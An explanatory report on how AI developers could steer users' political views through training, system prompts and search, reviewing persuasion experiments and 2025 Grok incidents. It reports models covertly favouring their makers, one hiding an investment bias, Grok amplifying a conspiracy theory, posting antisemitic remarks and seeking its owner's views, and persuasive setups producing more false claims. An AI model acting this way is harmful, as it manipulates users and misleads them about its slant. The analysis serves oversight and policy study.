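# Safeguards against AI developers steering public opinion through their models

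## How a developer can shape a model's political answers

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on these models, and people ask them about taxes, wars and candidates as well as everyday matters. The company that makes a model, its developer, decides a good deal about how it answers. A few developers supply most of the widely used chatbots, so one company's decision can change what millions of people read about a political question.

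Steering is a developer's deliberate shaping of a model's answers to move users' political or social views. Slant is a measurable lean in a model's political answers, whether intended or not. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or adopted several safeguards against steering. Developers can publish the instructions they give their models. Governments can demand political neutrality or treat hidden steering as consumer deception. The European Union requires the largest online services to assess the risks they pose to civic discourse. Outside auditors can test the models. How well these safeguards work depends on the stage of producing an answer at which the steering happens.

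### From training text to finished answer

A model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. The developer's data team chooses this text and could in principle remove newspapers with one political leaning or add more with another. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models and classified the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data, with a coefficient of 0.88.

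That correlation makes the text a plausible source of slant, though it does not prove that the text caused the stances. Changing the text would be a clumsy way to steer a model. Pretraining collections assembled by different teams held much the same views, so swapping one for another would change little. A developer would have to filter the text by viewpoint and then pay for a new pretraining run, which takes months. Users could not notice the filtering, and outsiders can check for it only where a developer releases its data, which the makers of the leading commercial chatbots do not do.

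A freshly pretrained model continues text and is poor at answering questions. The next stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. The developer gives it sample answers to imitate, then has people or other AI systems rate its answers, and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Over weeks or months, whoever writes the samples and the rating instructions can change the model's political answers. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), pointed out in a filing to the US Federal Trade Commission that no developer can complete this stage without value judgments, so there is no version of a chatbot without them to go back to. Citing David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, they add that even a representative panel of raters will tend to reproduce the norms of its own society and time. The groups were opposing a proposed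 policy on AI accuracy, but their technical point doesn't depend on their legal argument.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's slant comes from this stage. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared small open models from seven laboratories before and after post-training. Each model read short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had strayed over a border, and had to choose which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to even-handed. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Qwen was the extreme case, and the other three Chinese models ended near neutral or somewhat against China.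 The sample of seven models was also small.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a model's left or right lean comes from pretraining or post-training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises work in which models often look fairly neutral before post-training and further left after it, but also work that finds political orientations in the pretraining data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which covers bias in general, reports that one kind of bias stays close to its pretrained level while another grows with every later stage. The dispute hardly matters for a developer who wants to steer opinion, because both stages are available and users can't see either. Post-training costs less and is easier to target.

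The raters may in turn judge answers against a model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Staff and AI systems use the document to write thousands of sample questions and answers for post-training. The people who control it can rewrite a clause in an afternoon, but the change normally reaches users only after another round of training. Users cannot tell from a published specification whether the developer followed it in training.

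Developers can change a model's answers much faster through the system prompt than through training. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message, and anyone with the right access can edit it in minutes. When Grok began lecturing users about South Africa in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit made at 3:15 in the morning, as DiResta recounts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. Users noticed because the result was absurd. An instruction to mention one side's best argument second would have been harder to notice. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* concludes that impulsive owners edit the prompt, while a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion would work through training, where it could be subtler.

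Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The developer decides which search service the model uses, how it ranks the results and which sites it skips, and can change those settings within hours or days. Users can see some of the sources for an answer from the links under it, but they can't tell from those links what the developer left out.

The last method is to use filters, separate programs that inspect an answer before the user receives it and can block, replace or amend it. Engineers can change these quickly too. Users can spot a blocked answer more easily than a quiet edit, but even when an intervention is obvious, it can be hard to tell which part of the system caused it. In early 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of white Founding Fathers or a male pope got something else. DiResta infers that something between the request and the result had overridden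 the user. AI Futures Project traces the problem to a hidden line in the prompt, so the cause was probably an instruction, even though it looked like a filter from outside.

### Telling steering from slant

Outsiders can measure slant in a model's answers, but steering implies intent, which answers alone seldom establish. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) illustrates the problem. The study asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies, using 25 different wordings, and had AI judges score how favourably each model discussed each story. On a scale from 0 (no special treatment) to 1 (total favouritism towards the model's own maker), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no such favouritism. At each of the four companies whose models did, the newest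 model showed the least. This may be progress, or newer models may more often detect that they are being tested.

It is unknown why the four models lean toward their own developers. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation. It might instead have produced the same result by accident, by training on text from employees who think well of the company. Or the model, which can usually identify its developer, might have developed the tendency on its own. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, but only deliberate training would count as steering.

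Related work also finds leanings in models without showing that developers intended them. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose the influence. OpenAI's models showed no such tilt. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models from different regions describe prominent political figures. It found that the models' moral assessments appear to reflect their makers' worldview, which can get into a product without anyone deciding to put it there.

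In steering, a user asks an honest question and the developer has already influenced the answer. This differs from a political campaign using a chatbot to draft leaflets, where the user chooses the message, so rules on campaigning are the obvious remedy.

It is sometimes hard to say whether a developer is steering opinion. Suppose most economists think that rent control shrinks the supply of rental housing, and a developer trains its model to report expert consensus wherever one exists. Tenants who ask about a rent-control ballot measure now get an answer that counts against it, and a few change their vote, as the developer foresaw. The developer can say that it aimed at accuracy, that it did not choose the economists' conclusion, and that the same policy will produce answers that count against the other side on other topics. A critic can say that someone at the company chose which experts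 count, and that a finding about supply does not settle how much a current tenant's security is worth. The developer can't avoid the problem by having the model present economists as evenly divided, because that would misreport their views and may also change votes.

Consistency is probably the best test of whether a developer is steering opinion. A developer that reports expert consensus on factual matters, whichever side it favours, and leaves users to weigh the values is not steering, even if their opinions change as a result. A developer that cites experts on rent control but leaves them out when they favour stricter liability for AI companies is very likely steering.

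### Lindblom's circle

Liability for AI companies is an awkward topic for a chatbot because democracies rely on public opinion to keep companies in check. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described this difficulty in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he tried to explain why business holds a privileged position in countries where every citizen has one vote. The New York Review of Books summarized his answer in a 1978 review. Executives make large decisions, such as where to build or what technology to adopt, that neither voters nor customers really control. Governments need investment, so they give business much of what it asks for. Companies also spend heavily on politics and on promoting the values of free enterprise. Lindblom called the result circularity, because business helps form the voter preferences that are meant to govern it.

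Lindblom thought this could happen without a plot. In a 2000 interview, which Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* reproduces, he described a tacit message in favour of hierarchy and inequality that elites spread and come to believe themselves. If he was right, unplanned slant in a model's answers can create the same circularity as deliberate steering.

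Lindblom drew criticism from both directions. In *Neo-Pluralism*, Manley (1983) used Marxist class analysis to argue that Lindblom and his colleague Robert Dahl still treated public opinion as an independent force, when it is largely a product of economic power. On that view, chatbots add little to the influence economic power already has over public opinion. Smith studied postwar American lawmaking in *American Business and Political Power* and concluded that business loses legislative battles unless the public supports it. That is good news for democracy, but it also gives business more reason to try to control public opinion.

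The argument that chatbots give AI companies more influence over the voters who are supposed to hold them in check rests on several premises. The first, that voters have some hold over these companies, is hard to deny, since they elect the legislators who write safety and liability law. The second is that people rely on chatbots for political information. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. The third is that chatbots' answers can change opinions, as experiments on persuasion indicate. The last is that a developer can tilt answers where its own interests are at stake, and its points of influence over the model give it the means to do so. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured suggests that such tilts occur, although their test covered news about particular companies rather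 than AI policy in general.

The remaining premise is that users do not notice the steering, and this is where chatbots differ most from older corporate persuasion. When Mobil Oil disliked Lindblom's book, it bought an advertisement in *The New York Times* to attack it, and readers could see that the message came from Mobil. A chatbot answers the user's own question in private, in the same helpful tone it uses for advice on a leaking tap.

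The circle has gaps, however. Grok may be lenient toward xAI, but a user can ask Gemini the same question, and the uneven results across companies suggest that this would often help. Newspapers and broadcasters still report on AI companies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation stress that users argue back, supply their own sources and ask again. Lindblom also accepted that not everyone needs to be vigilant. In a market, he told his interviewer, perhaps 5% of shoppers watch prices closely and keep them down for the rest, and a similarly small group of active citizens might play a similar role in politics.

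These replies are much weaker where the companies' interests align than where they conflict. If the companies all want lighter regulation of AI, for example, a second chatbot may have the same lean on that question as the first. The attentive 5% can watch prices because they are printed on the shelf, whereas Finke and Casper needed thousands of scored answers to detect a lean that no ordinary conversation would reveal. Vigilant citizens need somebody to measure such leans and publish the results, which most of the proposed safeguards attempt to do.

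### Four questions for any safeguard

1. Which points of influence does it cover? A duty to publish system prompts leaves post-training untouched, and a determined developer can move its steering there.
2. Who checks compliance? It may be the developer itself, a regulator, a government customer or independent researchers, and they differ greatly in what they can inspect.
3. What follows a breach? The answer ranges from a fine or a lost contract to a bad week in the press, and sometimes it is nothing.
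4. Who could misuse it? An official with the power to punish slant must first decide which answers are slanted, and has political views too.

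## How far a slanted model moves people's views

The case for any of these safeguards depends on how much slanted answers change people's views. Researchers have tested this by having volunteers discuss politics with a chatbot and comparing their views with those of people who had a different conversation or none. In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade the volunteers. In others, it answered ordinary questions, sometimes with a hidden instruction to favor one side. A few tested writing assistants. Developer steering most resembles the experiments with a hidden instruction, because the developer has picked a side while the user expects plain information. Those experiments are fewer and smaller than the ones on outright persuasion, which supply most of the headline figures.

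### Chatbots told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations between chatbots and tens of thousands of adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue, on one of 707 issues balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

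Support for a presidential candidate seems to move less. Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in December 2025, randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The team found that participants in three countries moved towards the candidate they had preferred less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason for caution about real campaigns. That knowledge may have made them more resistant, so the 3.9-point shift could understate the effect on people who were not expecting an argument.

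*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people's views 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a human.

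In the longest follow-up so far, the same team asked 2,782 participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

People who change their answer on a survey may also not change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions. But effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always go together. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information, which change opinions most, do less to make people act.

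### Chatbots that lean while answering

The experiment closest to developer steering is in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported four policy proposals, on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned participants either to answer directly or to discuss it with a chatbot for three minutes first. Some chatbots had a hidden system prompt that gently instructed them to argue one side. Others used the same models but were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The researchers had picked models with a known lean on each topic, so even the chatbots not told to argue a side could pass on a slant.

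People ended up on the model's side 10.6 percentage points more often when a hidden instruction steered the model than when it had no such instruction. Unsteered models had no detectable effect, and Aldahoul and colleagues could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The studies of American campaign advertising they cite for comparison found shifts of 0.7 to 2.3 points in vote choice, though a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion on a policy. If the result holds, a developer can move opinion much more by adding a hidden instruction, which takes minutes, than through the slant that ordinary models already have.

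Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, reached a similar result with 299 Democrats and Republicans. They used hidden text to make GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, liberal or conservative, and compared these versions with a neutral one. In one task, participants asked the model about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played mayor and divided a city's spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points.

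People in that experiment often moved towards the model's side even when it opposed their own party. But on subjects that liberals tend to support, the liberal model moved people no further left than the supposedly neutral one, because the neutral one already pushed members of both parties leftwards. The team measured only immediate effects.

A chatbot can change people's choices through framing alone, without open partisanship or false statements. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending after talking to a chatbot. Some of the chatbots framed the question around particular values, and one stayed neutral. The framing changed people's budget choices.

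Two other studies found that models can shift people's views without being instructed to, which is hard to reconcile with the null result for unsteered models. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 935 registered US voters on the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Most of them had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. His supporters hardly changed, but 24% of the neutral participants moved to him and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions. According to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan,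 2026), the shifts were subtle but could occur even when the summaries were factually accurate.

The conflict may come from the subject matter, since models leaned extremely heavily toward one of the two candidates. Of the 18 models that Potter and colleagues polled, 16 chose Biden in all 100 simulated votes. Participants in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues also had only three minutes per proposal, which may be too short for an unprompted lean to show. On ordinary policy questions, the result from Aldahoul and colleagues deserves more weight because their sample was larger and they fixed their hypotheses in advance. It doesn't show that unsteered slant is harmless, since an effect too small for the experiment to detect could still add up over many conversations.

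A developer who wanted to avoid discovery would probably steer the model more subtly than by telling it to argue one side. None of these experiments measured how fast the effect shrinks as the instruction becomes subtler.

The evidence is thinnest for chatbots that help people write. Someone who accepts a chatbot's phrasing in a letter to a legislator might come to accept the opinion as well. Fisher and colleagues report that some earlier experiments with autocomplete suggestions found an influence on users and others found none. Their own budget task provides partial evidence, because participants brought the model their own draft and asked for comments, and 48% asked for its opinion outright. But dividing imaginary money is very different from writing an essay. A developer that slanted writing suggestions would also change what users published under their own names, and so reach people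 who had never used the chatbot.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Developers control post-training and the prompt, the two things that raised persuasiveness most in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, which differed only in its post-training. The team estimated that training a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones then available would add 3.2 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a widespread fear about AI in politics, added only about 0.4 points.

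The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would change the user's mind most, and sent the user that reply. This raised the shift in users' views from about 6 points to 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and matched the older GPT-4o. So the method is open to small groups as well as large companies, although small groups would still have to find an audience.

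The models made more factual claims under all of these methods. In the 2026 study, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people's views.

The more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but GPT-4o's figure fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt told it to supply information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The team estimated a shift of 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, and about 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate.

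However, the falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants also did not notice the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

Fact-checking would miss much of what a careful developer could do, because a selection of true claims might persuade about as well as a mixture of true and false ones, if there were enough of them. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, the liberal and conservative models used much the same rhetorical techniques and differed mainly in emphasis, with fairness prominent in one and security in the other.

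### From one conversation to an electorate

These experiments measure the effect on people who talked to a chatbot. A rough estimate of the effect on the whole public multiplies that by two further numbers:

average shift × share of the public exposed × share of the shift that lasts

Take a shift of 10 points, close to what Aldahoul and colleagues found for a steered model. For exposure, take the estimate, mentioned earlier, that 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. Suppose that 40% of the shift survives, as it roughly did after a month in the 2025 experiments. Then:

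10 × 0.13 × 0.40 = 0.52 points

Among 10 million voters, about 52,000 people would have changed sides. Each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap would change by about 104,000 votes, or one percentage point. That could decide a very close referendum but would not change the result of most.

The estimate is crude because its inputs come from different experiments and measure different things. The 40% comes from a scale of agreement, while the 10 points come from counting people who took the model's side. The estimate is still useful for finding out which input matters most, so the table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

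| Number changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 4 points | 0.21 points | 16 points | 0.83 points |
| Share exposed | 2% | 0.08 points | 50% | 2.0 points |
| Share that lasts | 14% | 0.18 points | 100% | 1.3 points |

The low shift is about what Lin and colleagues measured for a presidential candidate, and the high shift is the estimate for the most persuasive combination. The 14% is the share of the shift that remained after five to ten months, while 100% would apply to people who ask the model on the eve of a vote. The two exposure figures are illustrative.

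Exposure makes the largest difference, partly because it is the least certain of the three. Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, but we can't tell from that total how many ask a particular company's chatbot about a particular issue. Even the 13% covers every chatbot and every political subject. If half of those voters use the steering developer's product, and one in ten of them asks about the issue being steered, exposure falls to 0.65% and the result to about 0.03 points.

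A developer would therefore gain far more from slanting answers about a presidential race, which many people ask about, than from slanting answers about liability for AI companies, which few people ask about. To protect its own interests, it might do better to slant answers to a broader question, such as whether regulation slows economic growth.

Sceptics can argue that even an estimate of half a point is too high. Paid participants read what the chatbot writes, whereas people at home skim or stop reading. Hackenburg and colleagues say this may be the most important limit on their findings, because long, dense conversations change the most minds and few people may choose to have them. The effects also fade, and voters outside the laboratory hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, some of which will favour the other side.

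The objection about attention applies less to steering than to campaign chatbots, because a campaign has to persuade voters to talk to its bot, while a developer's users already come with questions. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. Aldahoul and colleagues also included in their analysis people who typed nothing during the three minutes, and still found a large effect.

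A model may be able to shift people's views without a long conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Even so, the message alone had most of the conversations' effect, and many chatbot answers are about that long.

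Fading matters less for people who keep using the model. Suppose a user has one steered conversation a month, each adds the full 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift remaining just before each new conversation then levels off at about 6.7 points, compared with 4 points a month after a single conversation. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up like this or whether people stop responding, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question as future work.

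The sceptics' best argument, at least on subjects where other sources disagree, is that people also get information from those sources. One company's steering would probably shift opinion by a small fraction of a point on most subjects, and by a point or more only where a large share of voters asked its chatbot about the same subject shortly before voting.

### Whether it helps to know

Several of the proposed safeguards work by informing users, so it matters whether people who know about a slant can resist it. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of the participants who talked to a biased model noticed the bias, but it influenced them about as much as it did the rest. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected. The sample was too small to settle whether noticing the bias or knowing about AI helps people resist it. *Labeling messages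 as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reached that conclusion by testing messages about public policy.

Warnings, which give people a reason to distrust a text, have worked better than labels that only identify it as machine-written. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views, and it gave them some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded fewer of those who had first read that it was politically biased.

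That distrust can be misplaced. In the experiment on misconceptions, ChatGPT defended the consensus of academic economists, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

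## Publishing the system prompt

If a developer publishes its chatbot's system prompt, users can read the instructions for themselves. With only a warning that the chatbot is biased, they have to guess where the bias lies. The prompt is also evidence of what the developer intended, which tests of a model's answers seldom provide.

Under this safeguard, the developer posts the exact instructions its chatbot is running on, and posts every change when it takes effect. Journalists, researchers, rival companies and curious users read the text and compare it with the previous version. When one of them finds an instruction that favours a side in a political dispute, they publicise it, and the developer has to defend or withdraw it. Few people need to read the prompt, because one attentive reader can alert everyone else. The only penalty for the developer is bad publicity.

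### The Grok incidents of 2025

Most of the evidence on how publishing system prompts works in practice comes from xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, also controls X, the social network where many people ask Grok questions.

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, X users asked the model who spread the most disinformation on the network and told it to show its instructions. The instructions it showed included an order to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change to the prompt. He said that a recruit from OpenAI had made the edit without asking anyone, that Musk had played no part, and that xAI reversed it once users complained (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Euronews (2025) checked Grok's answers and corroborated the reversal.

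The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, dates this incident to February 2024 in its July 2025 survey of company practice. The year is a mistake, because the news article the survey cites appeared on 24 February 2025.

At that time xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, but Grok would repeat them to users who asked, which was enough to reveal the cause. Users could not rely on this access, because the prompt included an instruction never to display it, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out. Babuschkin said the instruction was meant to keep Grok from pasting the prompt into answers by accident. By 13 April Grok's answer had changed again, and it now described the question as too difficult to settle. Without a dated record of the prompt, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had edited it,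 retrained the model or changed the search results.

In the South Africa incident of 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that the country's white population is the target of a genocide, in replies about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO Max. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports xAI's explanation that the unauthorised edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of code changes. xAI did not name the person. It promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files with their edit history. The prompts appeared there soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes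 after racist responses* (2025).

The edit was conspicuous enough to be discovered without a published prompt, but publication could have shown its wording. The version that circulated came from Grok itself, and chatbots often make up the instructions they report. AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that somebody inserted the text through a separate tool, in which case the published prompt would not have contained it. Even if the edit was in the prompt, a person who had bypassed review probably would not have posted it on GitHub by hand, so only automatic publication would have revealed it.

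Grok's system prompts were public by July 2025, and the safeguard had its clearest success that month, when outsiders read a political instruction and contested it within days. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, the next prompt change came that holiday weekend. xAI now instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that users had complained of a shift to the right and that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, had traced it to the new lines.

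*The New York Times* measured the effect of the edits, and The Decoder summarises the results in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A reader of the prompt could have predicted the direction of the change, but not which subjects it would affect.

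Also on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself MechaHitler. The programmer Simon Willison at first suspected the two lines that Hansen had noticed, which was a reasonable guess from the published text. xAI's engineers removed parts of the prompt, watched what changed, and blamed three other instructions, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had mistakenly restored these old instructions and was active for 16 hours.

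In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for the first of those lines in the published history of Grok's prompts and found it had never been there. So publishing the prompts didn't reveal the cause that xAI later gave, and it directed outsiders to the wrong lines. xAI's account may also be incomplete. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small edit to the prompt could push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training had left it unusually susceptible to such an edit.

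Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the published prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. On 15 July the company added a line requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis, and Willison (2025) found the edit on GitHub. Publishing the prompt let outsiders inspect this change, although it could not have revealed what caused the behaviour.

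### How the published text can differ from the live one

xAI published its prompts by hand, so the public copy was only as current as the last time somebody remembered to update it. That is enough to explain the missing line in July, though xAI may also have left it out on purpose. A reader cannot distinguish the two.

A published prompt can also be up to date and still omit what matters. Developers usually write prompts as templates, with placeholders that software fills in before each conversation. Most placeholders are harmless. They insert the date, for example, or add a paragraph about web search if the user has switched search on. But the inserted text can be anything. In this invented example, the developer publishes the template and leaves out the text that fills it:

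| What the developer publishes | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Be accurate and fair. Follow today's topic notes: TOPIC_NOTES | Be accurate and fair. Follow today's topic notes: When users ask about the AI liability bill, begin with its costs to small companies. |

The developer could replace the notes every morning while the published line stayed the same for years. Nobody has shown that a company does this with political content, but hidden additions exist. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The model gave the correct date although he hadn't supplied it, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model gave the same date in French.

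Some developers publish their system prompts only in part. Anthropic's published versions omit the descriptions of the tools available to Claude, such as web search. Grok offers users a choice of characters, each with its own prompt, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found several of these prompts exposed on Grok's website. xAI had instructed one character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 list of xAI's published prompts does not include the character prompts.

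Publishing the system prompt would not reveal steering done through training, which is the route AI Futures Project expects a patient company to take. A publication rule might even encourage that route, since it makes the quickest method, editing the prompt, the riskiest. Publication would still make steering harder, because an owner angry about an answer could no longer secretly change it within hours and would have to involve more staff, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

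### What readers can learn from a prompt

Even a complete and current prompt may be a poor guide to a model's answers. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026) reviewed 287 papers for claims about what system-level instructions can achieve and found that the claims conflict. In some studies, explicit instructions made unsafe answers less frequent or reduced bias. In others, models forgot instructions during long conversations or followed a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. Some models became less stable when researchers changed only the order of the instructions. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with a carefully worded prompt and officials assume that the model behaves accordingly.

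This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a prompt to show that a model is fair, because an instruction to be balanced does not establish that the answers are balanced. Somebody still has to test them. The problem matters less for catching a developer who is steering opinion, since an order to ignore criticism of the company's owner is evidence of intent even if the model follows it only half the time. Wording that looks harmless can also have bad effects. Few readers would have objected to an instruction to reply like a human, yet xAI listed it among the causes of the antisemitic posts.

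The political meaning of a prompt can also be hard to determine from its text. xAI could defend its line about media bias as advice to check sources, and Hansen could reasonably see it as a push to the right. Publishing the prompt lets both sides argue about the same words, but it does not settle who is correct.

It is also unclear who will read a published prompt. Anthropic's nine official prompts in a collection from July 2025 averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) assembled the collection for *Who Controls the Conversation?* and then surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Of these, 67.9% wanted developers to be open about their prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, such as whether they were asking for medical or legal advice, and the remaining 11% wanted no openness.

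The respondents weren't a cross-section of the public. About 44% used AI every day, and the survey had just shown them examples of prompts. Their preferences on the form of disclosure are more informative than the headline figure. The full text received 27% of their format selections and a summary 23%. More than half wanted the information when they first used a chatbot, and more than half wanted it when the developer updated the system. Few people will read 2,000 words at either point. A short notice that a political instruction had changed, with a link to the old and new wording, would probably reach more of them.

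### Which developers publish their prompts

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. The table combines these findings with those from the institute's July sheet and Willison's later observations.

| Developer | Chatbot prompts public? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since August 2024, with a log of changes | Covers the website and mobile apps but not the API; omits tool descriptions |
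| xAI | Yes in November 2025; uncertain in 2026 | Some live text was missing in July 2025 |
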